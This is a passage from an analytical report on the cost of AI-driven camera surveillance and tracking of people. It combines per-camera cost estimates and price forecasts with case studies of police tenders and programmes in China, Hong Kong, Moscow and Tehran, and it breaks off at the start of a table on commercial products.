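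The first column assumes that the existing cameras send usable video to one place. A city's cameras often belong to many organizations, and some cities would have to replace old cameras or pay for new links. Their costs would fall between the two columns.

### How the bill changes with the use

The estimate so far is for live watch-list following. Other uses need different amounts of computing and very different numbers of staff.

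Retrospective search needs very little computing. At $250 per camera-year, analysing one camera for an hour costs about three cents. Searching three hours of footage from 50 cameras for one person takes 150 camera-hours and costs about $4. Runpod bills by the second, so the city pays only for the time it uses. Thirty such searches a day would cost about $5 per camera-year. If each search takes an officer two hours, the force would need 13 people for this work and perhaps five engineers.

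Tracking the whole population uses the same software and cameras as following people on a watch list, so the computing costs the same $250. Staff costs depend on whether anyone checks the tracks. A state that only wants a searchable record can let the software run and look people up later, with the same 13 officers and ten engineers. Correct tracks for everyone would require staff to repair the errors. With 50 million sightings a day and 99.9% accuracy, 50,000 matches fail daily. At 30 seconds each, repairing them would take about 90 full-time employees, or about 900 at 99% accuracy. Both figures optimistically assume that the software can flag which matches to check.

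| Use | Computing | Staff | Total, existing cameras | Total, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search, 30 a day | $5 | $130 | $235 | $735 |
| Record of everyone, unchecked | $250 | $180 | $530 | $1,030 |
| Watch-list following, 100 people | $250 | $410 | $760 | $1,260 |
| Tracks of everyone, repaired, 99.9% accuracy | $250 | $640 | $990 | $1,490 |
| Tracks of everyone, repaired, 99% accuracy | $250 | $5,470 | $5,820 | $6,320 |

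The totals include $100 for licences. In the table, recording everyone's movements costs less than following 100 people live, because nobody has to sit in a control room. An error rate of 1% barely affects the cost of the unchecked record, but it makes repairing the tracks too expensive for almost any city. A state that wants correct tracks saves about $4,800 per camera-year by raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, roughly twenty times its spending on computing. It should therefore be willing to pay for a larger detector or sharper video.

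Processors rent for about the same price everywhere, but wages vary by country. Where these employees cost a quarter as much, the staff bill for watch-list following falls to about $100, and the total for existing cameras falls to $450. Computing is then the largest item, so cheaper processors would matter more to police there than in London or New York.

The cost per camera also depends on the size of the system. Ten engineers cost a city with 10,000 cameras $100 per camera, while one engineer costs a buyer with 100 cameras $1,000 per camera. Small buyers therefore depend on finished products from suppliers that spread their engineering costs over many customers and recover them through the licence fee.

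Computing could cost much less or much more than $250. A city that paid $2.10 an hour on contract and tracked people at 5 frames per second would pay about $70 for detection and tracking, or less if the detector stopped when a street was empty. A city that needed to detect people far from the camera could pay $800. With other costs unchanged, the total for an existing camera would range from about $630 to $1,360.

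Strategy& estimates that Gulf states could cut the funding they need by up to 30% if they also used the cameras to issue traffic fines, collect tolls and supply data to retailers. For a new camera at $1,260 a year, a 30% cut would save about $380, more than the cost of all its computing.

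## How the prices have moved and how far they can be projected

A city pays $760 a year to track people on a camera it already owns. About $250 of that is for computing, which has been getting cheaper by a quarter to a third each year, but the prices of cameras, memory chips and disks rose in 2026. Estimating when a poorer buyer could afford tracking requires projecting these prices, and tests on older technologies show that five-year projections are often wrong by a factor of two.

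### Processors

From 2023 to 2025, the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36 to 66%), according to quarterly estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The same amount of computing therefore became about 33% cheaper each year. In an older Epoch AI dataset of graphics processors, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, so computing became about 25% cheaper each year.

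Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Buyers who stayed with the same chip gained much less. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 8% a year after inflation.

A city that tracks people may not benefit from the newer chips. Epoch AI compares purchase prices with each chip's theoretical peak speed, and finds that a Blackwell chip called the GB200 offers 1.76 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100. But at late-2026 rents, detecting and tracking people costs over three times as much per camera on the closely related B200 as on the H100. The city would get the full 33% a year only if new chips also became cheaper for video, or if AI companies lost interest in old chips and the rents for those chips fell.

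### A fixed level of AI ability

The price of general AI models has fallen much faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this decline is six times as fast as the decline in computing prices and 18 times as fast as the decline in lithium battery prices.

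Prices for individual tasks can fall much faster. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a hard science test. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 less than 18 months later, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics tests.

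Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a rough rate of decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general. It also predicts that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities, which would eventually slow the fall in prices.

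Economists who measure prices differently find much slower declines. In the September version of Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*, the price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year, but that estimate changed substantially when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear trend for the most expensive class.

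None of Roodman's five benchmarks involves video. The price of processing video with a cheap general model has roughly doubled since Stanley's 2025 estimate, though today's models probably interpret video better, so the price of a fixed quality may well have fallen. But a city that sends in video from every camera all day pays for every token. Unless it can switch to a cheaper model that is good enough, Zhu's 10% a year is a safer guide to its bill than Roodman's 13-fold.

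### Disks and cameras

Hard disks have the longest price series of any item in the bill. *Recording Everything* (Villasenor, 2011), a Brookings Institution paper, traced the inflation-adjusted price of a gigabyte from about $85,000 in 1984 to about five cents in 2011, a tenfold fall every 4.2 years, or 42% a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found a similar fall of 44% a year in a separate 20-year series.

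Nobody seems to publish a comparable price series for surveillance cameras. Much of the $2,000 assumed for a new camera pays for its pole, cabling and installation, whose costs depend mostly on wages. A forecaster would do better to assume that this cost stays flat than to apply the rate at which computer hardware prices fall.

| Item | Period | Yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks, per gigabyte | 1984–2011 | −42% |
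| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 years, before 2015 | −36% |
| Graphics processors, per unit of computing | before 2023 | −25% |
| AI chips, per unit of computing | 2023–2025 | −33% |
| General AI, fixed benchmark score | 2023–2026 | −92% |
| General AI, same model, per token | 2025–2026 | −10% |
| Surveillance cameras | – | no long series |

### Two ways to project a price

The simpler method assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every year. This is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip:

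p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

where p₀ is today's price, t the number of years from now, and μ the yearly change in the logarithm of the price. For a 30% yearly fall, μ is ln 0.7, or about −0.36.

The other method, called Wright's law or the experience curve, assumes that the price falls by the same percentage each time total output doubles, because manufacturers learn by producing:

p = p₀ (x / x₀)^(−w)

where x is everything produced so far, x₀ is the total up to today, and w measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the price by 2^(−w).

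Wright's law and a fixed yearly rate give the same forecast if output grows steadily, but they differ when growth changes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.3 doublings. Combined with a 33% yearly fall in price, this implies that each doubling lowers the price by about 26%. If the AI boom slows and total output doubles only every two years, Wright's law predicts that the price will fall 14% a year, leaving 47% of today's price after five years, while the fixed rate still predicts a fall of 33% a year, leaving 14%.

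Wright's law also gives a reason to expect camera prices to fall slowly, because the world already has so many cameras that total output takes many years to double. In the past, though, the choice between the two methods rarely mattered. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them on historical data and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, so using both does not give a forecaster two independent forecasts.

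### Testing projections on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the fixed yearly rate on 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each technology, they chose past dates, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the real costs.

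Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk. Each year it moves by μ plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a shortage raises prices this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. The variance of the logarithm of the cost after τ years is about

σ² (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the trend itself. An estimate from m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies that by τ². The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

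Suppose a cost has fallen 30% a year for ten years, with σ = 0.2. After five years the central forecast is 0.7⁵, or 17% of today's cost. The variance of the log cost is 0.04 × (5 + 25/10) = 0.30, so its standard deviation is 0.55. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.90, on each side. Dividing and multiplying 17% by e^0.90, or about 2.5, gives a range of 7% to 41%.

This range is probably too narrow, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.29 for a 30% yearly fall. They also found that actual squared forecast errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Their best explanation is that shocks tend to persist, so a bad year makes the next year more likely to be bad. The last column of the table uses their correction for this.

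| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range, σ = 0.2 | 90% range, σ = 0.29 | 90% range, σ = 0.29, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 29–82% | 23–103% | 20–119% |
| 5 | 17% | 7–41% | 5–62% | 3–92% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.6–12% | 0.3–24% | 0.2–48% |

With the correction, a technology that has been getting 30% cheaper every year could cost almost as much in five years as it does now. Computing now costs $250 per camera-year. The central forecast for five years from now is about $42, and the corrected range is about $8 to $230. The upper end matters more to a forecaster who wants to avoid predicting cheap tracking too early. The lower end matters little to a city, because computing would be nearly free but staff would cost as much as before.

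Farmer and Lafond also found that over long horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Their errors shrank steadily as they increased the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16. The AI chip series covers less than three years, which is too short for their formula for the expected squared error, because it requires more than three yearly changes. With such a short record, the estimated trend also depends on the method. Applied to the chips, Farmer and Lafond's method, which uses only the first and last prices, gives about 40% more performance per dollar each year, while Epoch AI gets 49% by fitting a line through all twelve quarters.

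### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

Memory chips show that a long downward trend in prices can reverse sharply. Manufacturers have moved production to the high-bandwidth chips that AI data centres need, leaving less capacity for other memory. Counterpoint Research's *600% Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos' Broadband Router, Set-Top Box Supply* (2026) found in February that memory for consumer devices cost about seven times as much as a year before.

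By Farmer and Lafond's figures for memory, the price should have fallen by about 36% that year, and a typical shock was 0.38 on the logarithmic scale. A sevenfold rise is about six standard deviations above the trend, which is practically impossible under their model. This somewhat overstates how surprising the rise was, because their series covers memory in general, while the worst rises hit older types that manufacturers were abandoning. However, cameras and routers use these older types.

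The memory shortage affected camera makers early. Hikvision, one of the largest, told partners in its *Price Adjustment Notice* (2025) that prices would rise from 1 August 2025 because Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had cut production of older memory. It left the percentages to its local subsidiaries. The market research company Novaira Insights called the 2026 price increases in video surveillance unprecedented, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Novaira* (2026). Large AI companies were also buying the high-capacity disks that video recorders use. Buyers who used to wait four to six weeks for equipment were waiting 12 to 52.

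Novaira's summary gives no average price rise, but other sources help with the size:

- RFID世界网's *存储涨价四倍，小米也扛不住* (2026), a November article from a Chinese trade site, puts the main chip of a network camera, with one gigabyte of built-in memory, at just over $2 a year earlier and more than $8 now. Xiaomi raised the prices of its cameras by 10 to 20%.
- Deng (2026), in *In China's electronics hub, a memory chip crisis is hitting consumers hard*, reported in July that key memory products in Shenzhen cost five times as much as before.
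- Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124%* gives the average rise since 2025 for the kind of storage that many small cameras use. Some products rose by 261%.

A fourfold rise in the price of a chip added only 10 to 20% to the price of a finished household camera. A city's costs rise by a smaller percentage. Suppose the camera accounts for $500 of the $2,000 installed price. A 20% rise adds $100, or about $12 a year over eight years. If disks double in price, storing 30 days of video costs about $30 more a year. Together these add roughly 3% to the $1,260 that a new camera costs per year. The shortage raises a small shop's costs by a larger percentage, since the recorder is a larger part of its bill. For a city, a year's wait for equipment could delay a project more than the higher price does.

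The shortage has not eased. Counterpoint Research thought in February that prices might peak in the first half of 2026. According to RFID世界网, the Chinese camera industry also expected relief by June, but in November camera brands were still receiving only 60 to 70% of the chips they ordered, and memory makers expected shortages until the end of 2027. *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026) reports that Samsung's finance chief expected shortages to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028.

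The newest figures come from related markets. Blackmagic Design, a maker of film and television equipment, raised the prices of 36 products in October. Grigonis (2026), in *Camera production dropped by nearly 30 percent*, reported on 1 December that consumer camera makers had produced nearly 30% fewer cameras in October than a year earlier, while warning of scarce memory.

Manufacturers are finding ways to spend less on memory, so camera prices may fall before memory prices do. RFID世界网 describes a chip designer that cut the memory in its camera chips by 20 to 40%, and camera makers that buy memory salvaged from old phones and servers for about a third of the price of new memory. Redesigning a camera to use separate memory takes three to six months, and salvaged memory fails more often.

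### Villasenor's forecast of recording everything

Villasenor used the disk trend to predict that authoritarian governments would soon be able to record nearly everything said or done within their borders. His largest example was the Chinese city of Chongqing, which was installing up to 500,000 cameras for 12 million people. If each camera sent three megabits a second, a year of video would fill about 5.9 million terabytes. Disks to hold it would have cost about $300 million in 2011, or $600 per camera. He forecast that by 2020 storing a year of video would cost $3 million, about 25 cents per resident.

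That forecast requires a disk price of about 50 cents a terabyte, but large disks sold for roughly $20 a terabyte in 2020. At that price, storing Chongqing's video would have cost about $120 million a year, or $10 per resident, which is 40 times the forecast. Even at $10 a terabyte, the cost would have been 20 times the forecast. Disk prices fell by roughly 10% a year after 2011, compared with 42% a year before that.

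An error range would have helped Villasenor's forecast, but not enough. Farmer and Lafond's figures for hard disks, with a 20-year record and their correction for persistent shocks, give a 90% range for a nine-year forecast whose top is about 13 times the central value. Villasenor had almost three decades of very steady data, but the trend broke almost as soon as he published.

His estimate for location records has held up much better. He calculated that the positions of a million people, logged every five minutes for a year, would fit on about one terabyte, which cost about $50 in 2011. Storage for 50 million people cost under $3,000. Governments could not yet produce such records from street cameras because they lacked software that could turn video into routes.

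## What governments have built and paid for

Police forces now buy software that traces people's routes from street video, and some publish their tenders and budgets. These documents help to check the estimates that tracking people costs $760 a year on an existing camera and $1,260 on a new one. The table converts prices at RMB 6.8 and HK$7.8 to the dollar.

| Buyer | What the money buys | Price | Use it supports |
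|---|---|---|---|
| Yaodu, a town in Sichuan | 175 cameras that raise alerts about unusual behaviour | $132,000, or $760 per camera | none of the three levels |
| A county in south-west China | platform for analysing people's movements | $200,000 | record of the population |
| Pudong police, Shanghai | eight servers to analyse video, one to store the results | $353,000 at most | any, depending on the software |
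| Xuchang police, Henan | equipment for searching stored video | $385,000 at most | retrospective search |
| Hong Kong police | about 55,500 more cameras by 2031 | $521 million, or $9,400 per camera | retrospective search, with faces |

The Hong Kong contract costs almost 4,000 times as much as Yaodu's. Much of that difference is the cost of building a network. A police force that already has cameras can add the ability to search them for the price of a few servers.

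### Chinese police add software to old cameras

China built most of its police camera network in the mid-2010s. Analysts estimate that the hardware and installation cost RMB 300 billion, about $44 billion, or $30 per resident. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, found budgets of roughly RMB 1 million to 10 million per district ($150,000 to $1.5 million) in 12 recent tenders for upgrades.

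The upgrades are cheap because many forces keep their existing cameras. A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that new AI cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, so some authorities replace only the servers between the cameras and the data centre. The new servers analyse the video locally, which also cuts cloud computing costs.

Their main new ability is searching recorded footage using ordinary language. Police can now type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get matching clips, whereas with the older software they needed a picture of a person to find more footage of them.

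In August 2026, police in Xuchang, a city in Henan province, took bids for equipment that searches large volumes of video quickly, including a portable version for a single officer. The price limit of RMB 2.62 million also covers storage and network equipment. Spread over an assumed five years, that is $77,000 a year, which is of the same order as the earlier estimate of about $50,000 a year for the computing needed to run 30 searches a day.

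In April 2026 the police in Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, sought to add eight video analysis servers and one server that stores features by time and place, which is in effect a gallery for matching people between cameras. The spending limit was RMB 2.4 million. 上海市公安局黄浦分局's *2026年图像感知系统运维巡检服务项目* (2026), a tender from the police in neighbouring Huangpu, sets a higher budget, RMB 3.5 million ($515,000), just for a year of inspection and upkeep of their existing system.

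Some local governments cannot afford even these sums. Olcott reports that several have paid late or not at all for existing contracts. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, and one person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems. People in the industry still expect spending to rise quickly, because the government wants more AI in the cameras and the weather has worn out many of the old ones.

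Officials justify the upgrades on public safety grounds. Public security minister Wang Xiaohong told police in 2024 to move towards predicting crime, and the push followed a series of violent street attacks. The existing networks have also helped with road safety and the response to fires and floods. Industry executives told Olcott that the new servers save the police in Hangzhou a lot of time, but gave no figures for time saved or crimes solved.

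Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese surveillance at Claremont McKenna College, thinks the attacks exposed the limits of the old system, which is poor at working out the intentions of people the police aren't already watching. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch objects to the aim and warns that the surveillance is becoming more comprehensive. The technology is also spreading beyond the richest cities. The AI company Anthropic has warned that China could expand AI monitoring significantly by 2028, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

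### Beihai's files on its residents

Beihai, a port city of about 1.9 million people on China's south coast, has a more ambitious system. The city's police (北海市公安局) issued a tender, *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目*, for maintaining their camera systems from 2026 to 2028 and expanding what they call trajectory reconstruction. The expansion will roughly triple the number of camera feeds that trajectory reconstruction can use, from 3,122 to 9,322.

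Only 322 of those feeds carry video and the other 9,000 carry still pictures, so the cameras themselves probably detect people and send only the images worth keeping. The system must be able to handle 24.5 million pictures a day, about 13 per resident. The supplier must sort up to 16.8 million of these into files, one for each person, and link the files to a provincial platform that adds real names.

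This needs little computing. The police ask for at least 20 graphics cards of the T4 class, an NVIDIA model from 2018. The earlier estimate for tracking people live on 10,000 cameras was 79 H100s, which are far more powerful. Beihai avoids most of that computing because its servers don't have to find people in video many times a second. At the speed NVIDIA measured for an image network, one L40S card could compute an embedding for every picture, even in the busiest hour. Renting it would cost about $9,500 a year, or $1 per feed.

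Beihai's police don't get continuous tracking. They get a list of times and places where the software recognised someone, so officers can't follow a person live down a street. But the method also limits errors, because the software can identify a person afresh from each clear face. A wrong match puts one picture in the wrong file and doesn't affect the next sighting. Merging two people's files does more damage, because both records are then wrong.

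The police also list equipment that the supplier must maintain, including a tool for searching for passers-by, a service that files portraits, and a system that compares faces with those of "key persons", people whom the police have singled out for attention. This equipment is already installed, so Beihai has equipment for retrospective search, spotting people on a list and recording everyone's movements. The tender is not evidence of how well any of it works.

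Many of the cameras are placed where they can link a face to an address. Beihai has 2,600 face cameras in 1,300 residential compounds and another 946 in its school security system. The vehicle software must recognise more than 9,500 models from the front. It must also detect whether the driver is wearing a mask, smoking or using a phone, and identify the colour of the driver's top. These details could help the police tell apart people who drive the same car.

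The police give operational needs and an assessment by the provincial police department as reasons for the expansion. The assessment is a reason to treat the number of feeds with caution, because a city judged on how many cameras it connects may connect more than its detectives can use.

Other places in China besides Beihai have sought such files. In 2022 Reuters reviewed about 50 tenders, from 22 of the country's 31 main administrative divisions, for software that builds a file on each person and updates it automatically. The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025) describes the $200,000 county platform in the table above, which analyses people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations".

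### Hong Kong's 60,000 cameras

In Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), the police ask for HK$4.07 billion ($521 million) to expand their SmartView camera network. By the end of 2025 they had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected another 6,000 that belonged to other departments and organisations. They plan to reach a total of about 60,000 cameras in 2028 and add 6,500 more by 2031. Lawmakers approved the money on 27 March, despite worries about the cost, according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026).

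| Item | HK$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic network | 1,311 | 32% |
| Design, installation and support services | 956 | 24% |
| Servers, cameras, storage and network equipment | 893 | 22% |
| Software | 353 | 9% |
| Contract staff to manage the project | 216 | 5% |
| Contingency | 203 | 5% |
| Site work, training, testing and audits | 134 | 3% |
| **Total** | **4,066** | **100%** |

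The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion* reports that security chief Chris Tang told lawmakers the cameras account for only 1% of the spending. Even if the memory shortage doubled the price of every camera, total spending would rise by about 1%.

The HK$4.07 billion leaves out running costs and the police's own staff. With both, the programme costs HK$5.69 billion ($730 million) over the eleven years to 2037. If the target of 60,000 includes the 11,000 cameras already in the network, the programme adds about 55,500 cameras. Hong Kong will pay roughly $1,350 per camera-year, counting each camera from when it is due to join the network.

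Hong Kong's budget doesn't include control-room operators who follow people live, so the closest comparison in the earlier estimate is $950 for a new camera. Hong Kong pays about 40% more than that, and the true gap is probably larger, because some of the 55,500 cameras belong to other organisations and need only a connection. Much of the difference comes from the network. Fibre costs about $3,000 per added camera, or around $275 a year over eleven years, while the estimate allowed $120 a year. Sending embeddings instead of video, as Lin and colleagues do, would avoid some of this cost.

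The price may also be higher because the police proposed to hire a supplier directly, without open bidding. They said they needed a secure supply chain and a stable connection with the first phase. About HK$1.1 billion of the spending falls in 2031–32, the year after the system should be complete. The police don't explain why, but the money could pay for replacing equipment that will be several years old by then.

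From 2032, the police expect to spend about HK$52 million a year on contract technicians and on officers who manage the system. That is $120 per added camera, close to the earlier estimate of $100 for engineers.

#### What the system does

Hong Kong switched on facial recognition across its CCTV network on 16 November 2026, as CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports. Before that, the software could read number plates and estimate the size of crowds. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the police will match faces only for specific searches, because they don't have enough computing power to do it continuously on every camera. CaraComp sells face comparison software and relies on press reports for this claim.

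For now, the network supports retrospective search. The Croydon pilot did almost the reverse, checking every passing face but covering only a few streets.

CaraComp objects that a limit based on computing power will disappear as computers get cheaper. Judging by the budget, it could disappear sooner. At the earlier estimate of $250 per camera-year, analysing 60,000 cameras live would cost about $15 million a year. Hong Kong will spend an average of $66 million a year on the expansion, so live tracking would add less than a quarter to that. Tang had already told lawmakers that AI "will naturally be applied to people", for instance to track a suspect, according to The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025).

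In a statement reported by the state-run Global Times (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*), the Hong Kong police promise that officers will review anything the system flags before acting on it, and that the force will keep personal data for no more than six months. Six months of data would still be enough for a very detailed record of everyone's movements if the police chose to build one. The statement also lists national security among the network's purposes, so the police won't use it only for robberies and missing children.

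#### What the police claim for it

The police credit SmartView with helping to solve 990 cases, including murders and robberies, between April 2024 and February 2026. By mid-November the total had reached nearly 2,200 cases, with more than 2,800 arrests, according to CaraComp. The police therefore added about 1,200 cases in nine months, compared with 990 in the first 23. More cameras can explain part of the rise, but the police may also have changed how they count cases.

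Neither figure shows how many cases the police would have solved anyway, perhaps by collecting recordings from each building, as they did before. Almost all of these cases came before facial recognition was available, so they are evidence for having cameras, not for adding face matching to them. The first phase concentrated on places with a lot of crime and many pedestrians, Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung said in The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026), so later cameras will probably help less often.

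Leung also argues that AI will spare officers the time-consuming work of reviewing footage, but the force's own estimate of the benefit is small. It expects to save HK$19.7 million ($2.5 million) of labour a year from 2028, enough to pay about 42 employees $60,000 each. That is less than the HK$25.7 million a year the police will spend on their own staff to manage the system. The force can't cut any posts, because the time is saved in small amounts across many officers. If Hong Kong's accounts are right, a city would buy such a system to do things detectives can't do at all, such as searching every camera in the city for one face, rather than to save money on detectives.

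### Moscow, Tehran and cameras that an enemy can use

Moscow has nearly 300,000 cameras, according to *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (The Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. That is about one for every 45 residents, while Hong Kong will have about one for every 110 in 2031. If Moscow tracked people live on all of its cameras, the computing would cost an estimated $75 million a year, at $250 per camera, or less than $6 per resident. The investigation gives no contract price or crime results for the network.

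In May 2026 Alexander Bortnikov, the director of Russia's security service, told regional security chiefs that the country's surveillance system had become a vulnerability. He was reacting to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Israeli intelligence had taken huge amounts of footage from Tehran's traffic cameras and used AI to help work out when and where Khamenei would meet his closest aides.

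Israel's analysts mapped Tehran, looked for patterns in the behaviour of senior officials' bodyguards, and picked out targets from millions of hours of video from cameras that Iran had paid for. Their agency combined retrospective search with watch-list following for a small number of people, and could spend almost anything on each of them. The analysts also had human informants and other intelligence, so the outcome doesn't show what they could have done with video alone.

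Iranian hackers got into security cameras in Israel, but the footage was of limited value because they had no way to process the constant stream of images. Israel had also stolen video, and could search it well. Small companies can supply such tools too. Conntour, a start-up with 15 staff, sells natural-language video search to Israeli intelligence and to Singapore's home affairs ministry.

Intelligence officers can now search by typing a description of an event, such as two men handing over a bag, or a car that passes the same place several times in a short period. Older tools offered only a few dozen preset searches. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, considers this the interesting development in the investigation. He argued earlier that AI makes mass spying possible, just as computers and networks made mass surveillance possible. A watcher can record everyone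 without AI, but needs something that understands the recordings to learn what everyone is doing.

Some of the claims go further than the published tests support. Officials told the Financial Times that they can search for someone who has changed clothes several times in a day, but even the best methods still recognise people poorly across clothing changes on DeepChange. The agencies may instead rely on faces, on cars or on narrowing the search to the few people who could have been in a place at a given time. They may also tolerate many wrong results because they have analysts to check them. The officials and companies who described these successes had reasons to make the tools sound impressive, and they gave no error rates.

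The investigation does include one well-known failure, the search for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel and its allies put enormous effort into finding him, and even used gait analysis to search crowds for his long stride. Israeli forces killed him a year later in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him in his last moments, but he went unrecognised because he wore goggles and had wrapped a scarf tightly round his head. Gait also did poorly as an identifier in FarSight's tests. But cameras can only find a person who passes them, so the search may have failed more because of where he hid than because of the software.

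Fear of hacking is already making surveillance systems harder to buy and run. Russian engineers shut down parts of a separate system that protects Vladimir Putin, and restored it only after trying to cut it off completely from the internet. India set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for banning Chinese cameras, so its cities can no longer buy from Hikvision and will probably pay more for new cameras or wait longer for them. The fear seems reasonable given what happened in Iran. Its government installed new cameras to watch protests in December 2025, and Israel hacked those as well and used them to identify members of the Basij, the regime's paramilitary force.

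### What the Guiyang test tested

The best-known demonstration of city-wide tracking took place in 2017, long before these systems. BBC reporter John Sudworth let police in Guiyang, in south-west China, photograph him and mark him as a suspect. He then got out of a car near the city centre and walked towards the bus station, and the police found him in seven minutes. Articles still present the test as a sign of what cameras can do, most recently *Man tries to disappear in a city with AI surveillance* (Edwards, 3 December 2026).

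The police showed that their cameras could recognise one person from a recent photograph and send an alert, and that officers could then reach him quickly. But the test was an easy version of following someone on a watch list, because Sudworth had just given the police a good picture and made no attempt to hide from the cameras, and the police knew that the test was happening.

The cameras didn't have to be very accurate to find Sudworth. He pointed out three on a single bridge. If each missed 45% of the people on its list, as FarSight did at long range with faces visible, and the misses were independent, at least one would still catch him 91% of the time. The test was also a single trial, which a system that finds its target only half the time would have an even chance of passing.

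Nobody reported how many other people the system flagged that day, so the test gave no information about false alarms, which matter most in live use. Nor did anyone report how long the watch list was or how many officers were waiting to respond. The police also didn't have to follow Sudworth by his clothes after losing sight of his face, since one good face match near the bus station was enough. The test is therefore weak evidence about handoffs between cameras and no evidence about following hundreds of people at once.

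### What contracts leave out

A tender proves that an official wanted a system and thought the money was available, but not that anyone delivered it. Reuters found announcements of winning bids for only a little more than half of its 50 documents. Some of the other projects may have gone ahead without an announcement, while others may have stalled for lack of money or because departments wouldn't share their data. Experts told Reuters that cost and bureaucracy could leave China with disconnected systems.

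Tenders are the best public record of what police want and roughly what they expect to pay. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) collected about 76,000 Chinese tender notices from 2004 to 2020. In one, officials in a Guangdong township planned to position new face cameras based on where they expected residents to go each day. But cities that decide against buying because of the price leave no notice, so a forecaster who counts tenders will overestimate how many cities find tracking affordable.

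The published price also covers only part of the cost. Hong Kong's headline figure is 71% of what the programme will cost over eleven years, and the police plan to pay their own staff from existing budgets. The accounts leave out the officers who check the matches and go out to find people. In the earlier estimate, control-room operators alone cost $310 per camera-year for following 100 people. If a force takes staff from other duties, it loses the work they would have done there.

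Equipment fails more often than announcements suggest. Beihai's police require 97% of cameras to be online, which allows about 280 of 9,322 feeds to be down at any time. They count a camera as offline if its picture freezes, leaves block its view or it has turned too far from its proper angle. If a camera stays broken for more than 15 days, they fine the supplier ten times the daily rate. Rules this specific usually come from experience with such failures. The supplier doesn't receive 35% of its money until the contract ends, and every payment depends on the city's finance office releasing the funds.

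The government documents include almost no accuracy figures. Beihai's police set no limit on how many pictures may end up in the wrong person's file, and Hong Kong's funding request has no target for missed or false matches. Without such figures, a buyer can't tell whether a system follows 10% or 90% of people across the city.

Some governments may not mind if their tracking systems are inaccurate. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told The New York Times that surveillance doesn't have to be very accurate to have the effect authorities want. People who believe they are being watched hesitate to do anything the government might dislike. A government with that aim can get its money's worth from cameras that often mistake one person for another. Its purchases show that it can afford the cameras, but are weak evidence that they can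 follow anyone.

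## What firms sell and what criminals have done

Most towns can't pay for a network like Hong Kong's, and most shops have no engineers who could build a tracking system, so firms sell them tracking as a finished product, usually for a yearly fee. What buyers can do with the product depends mostly on whose cameras they can search.

| Product | What it follows | Cameras it can search |
|---|---|---|
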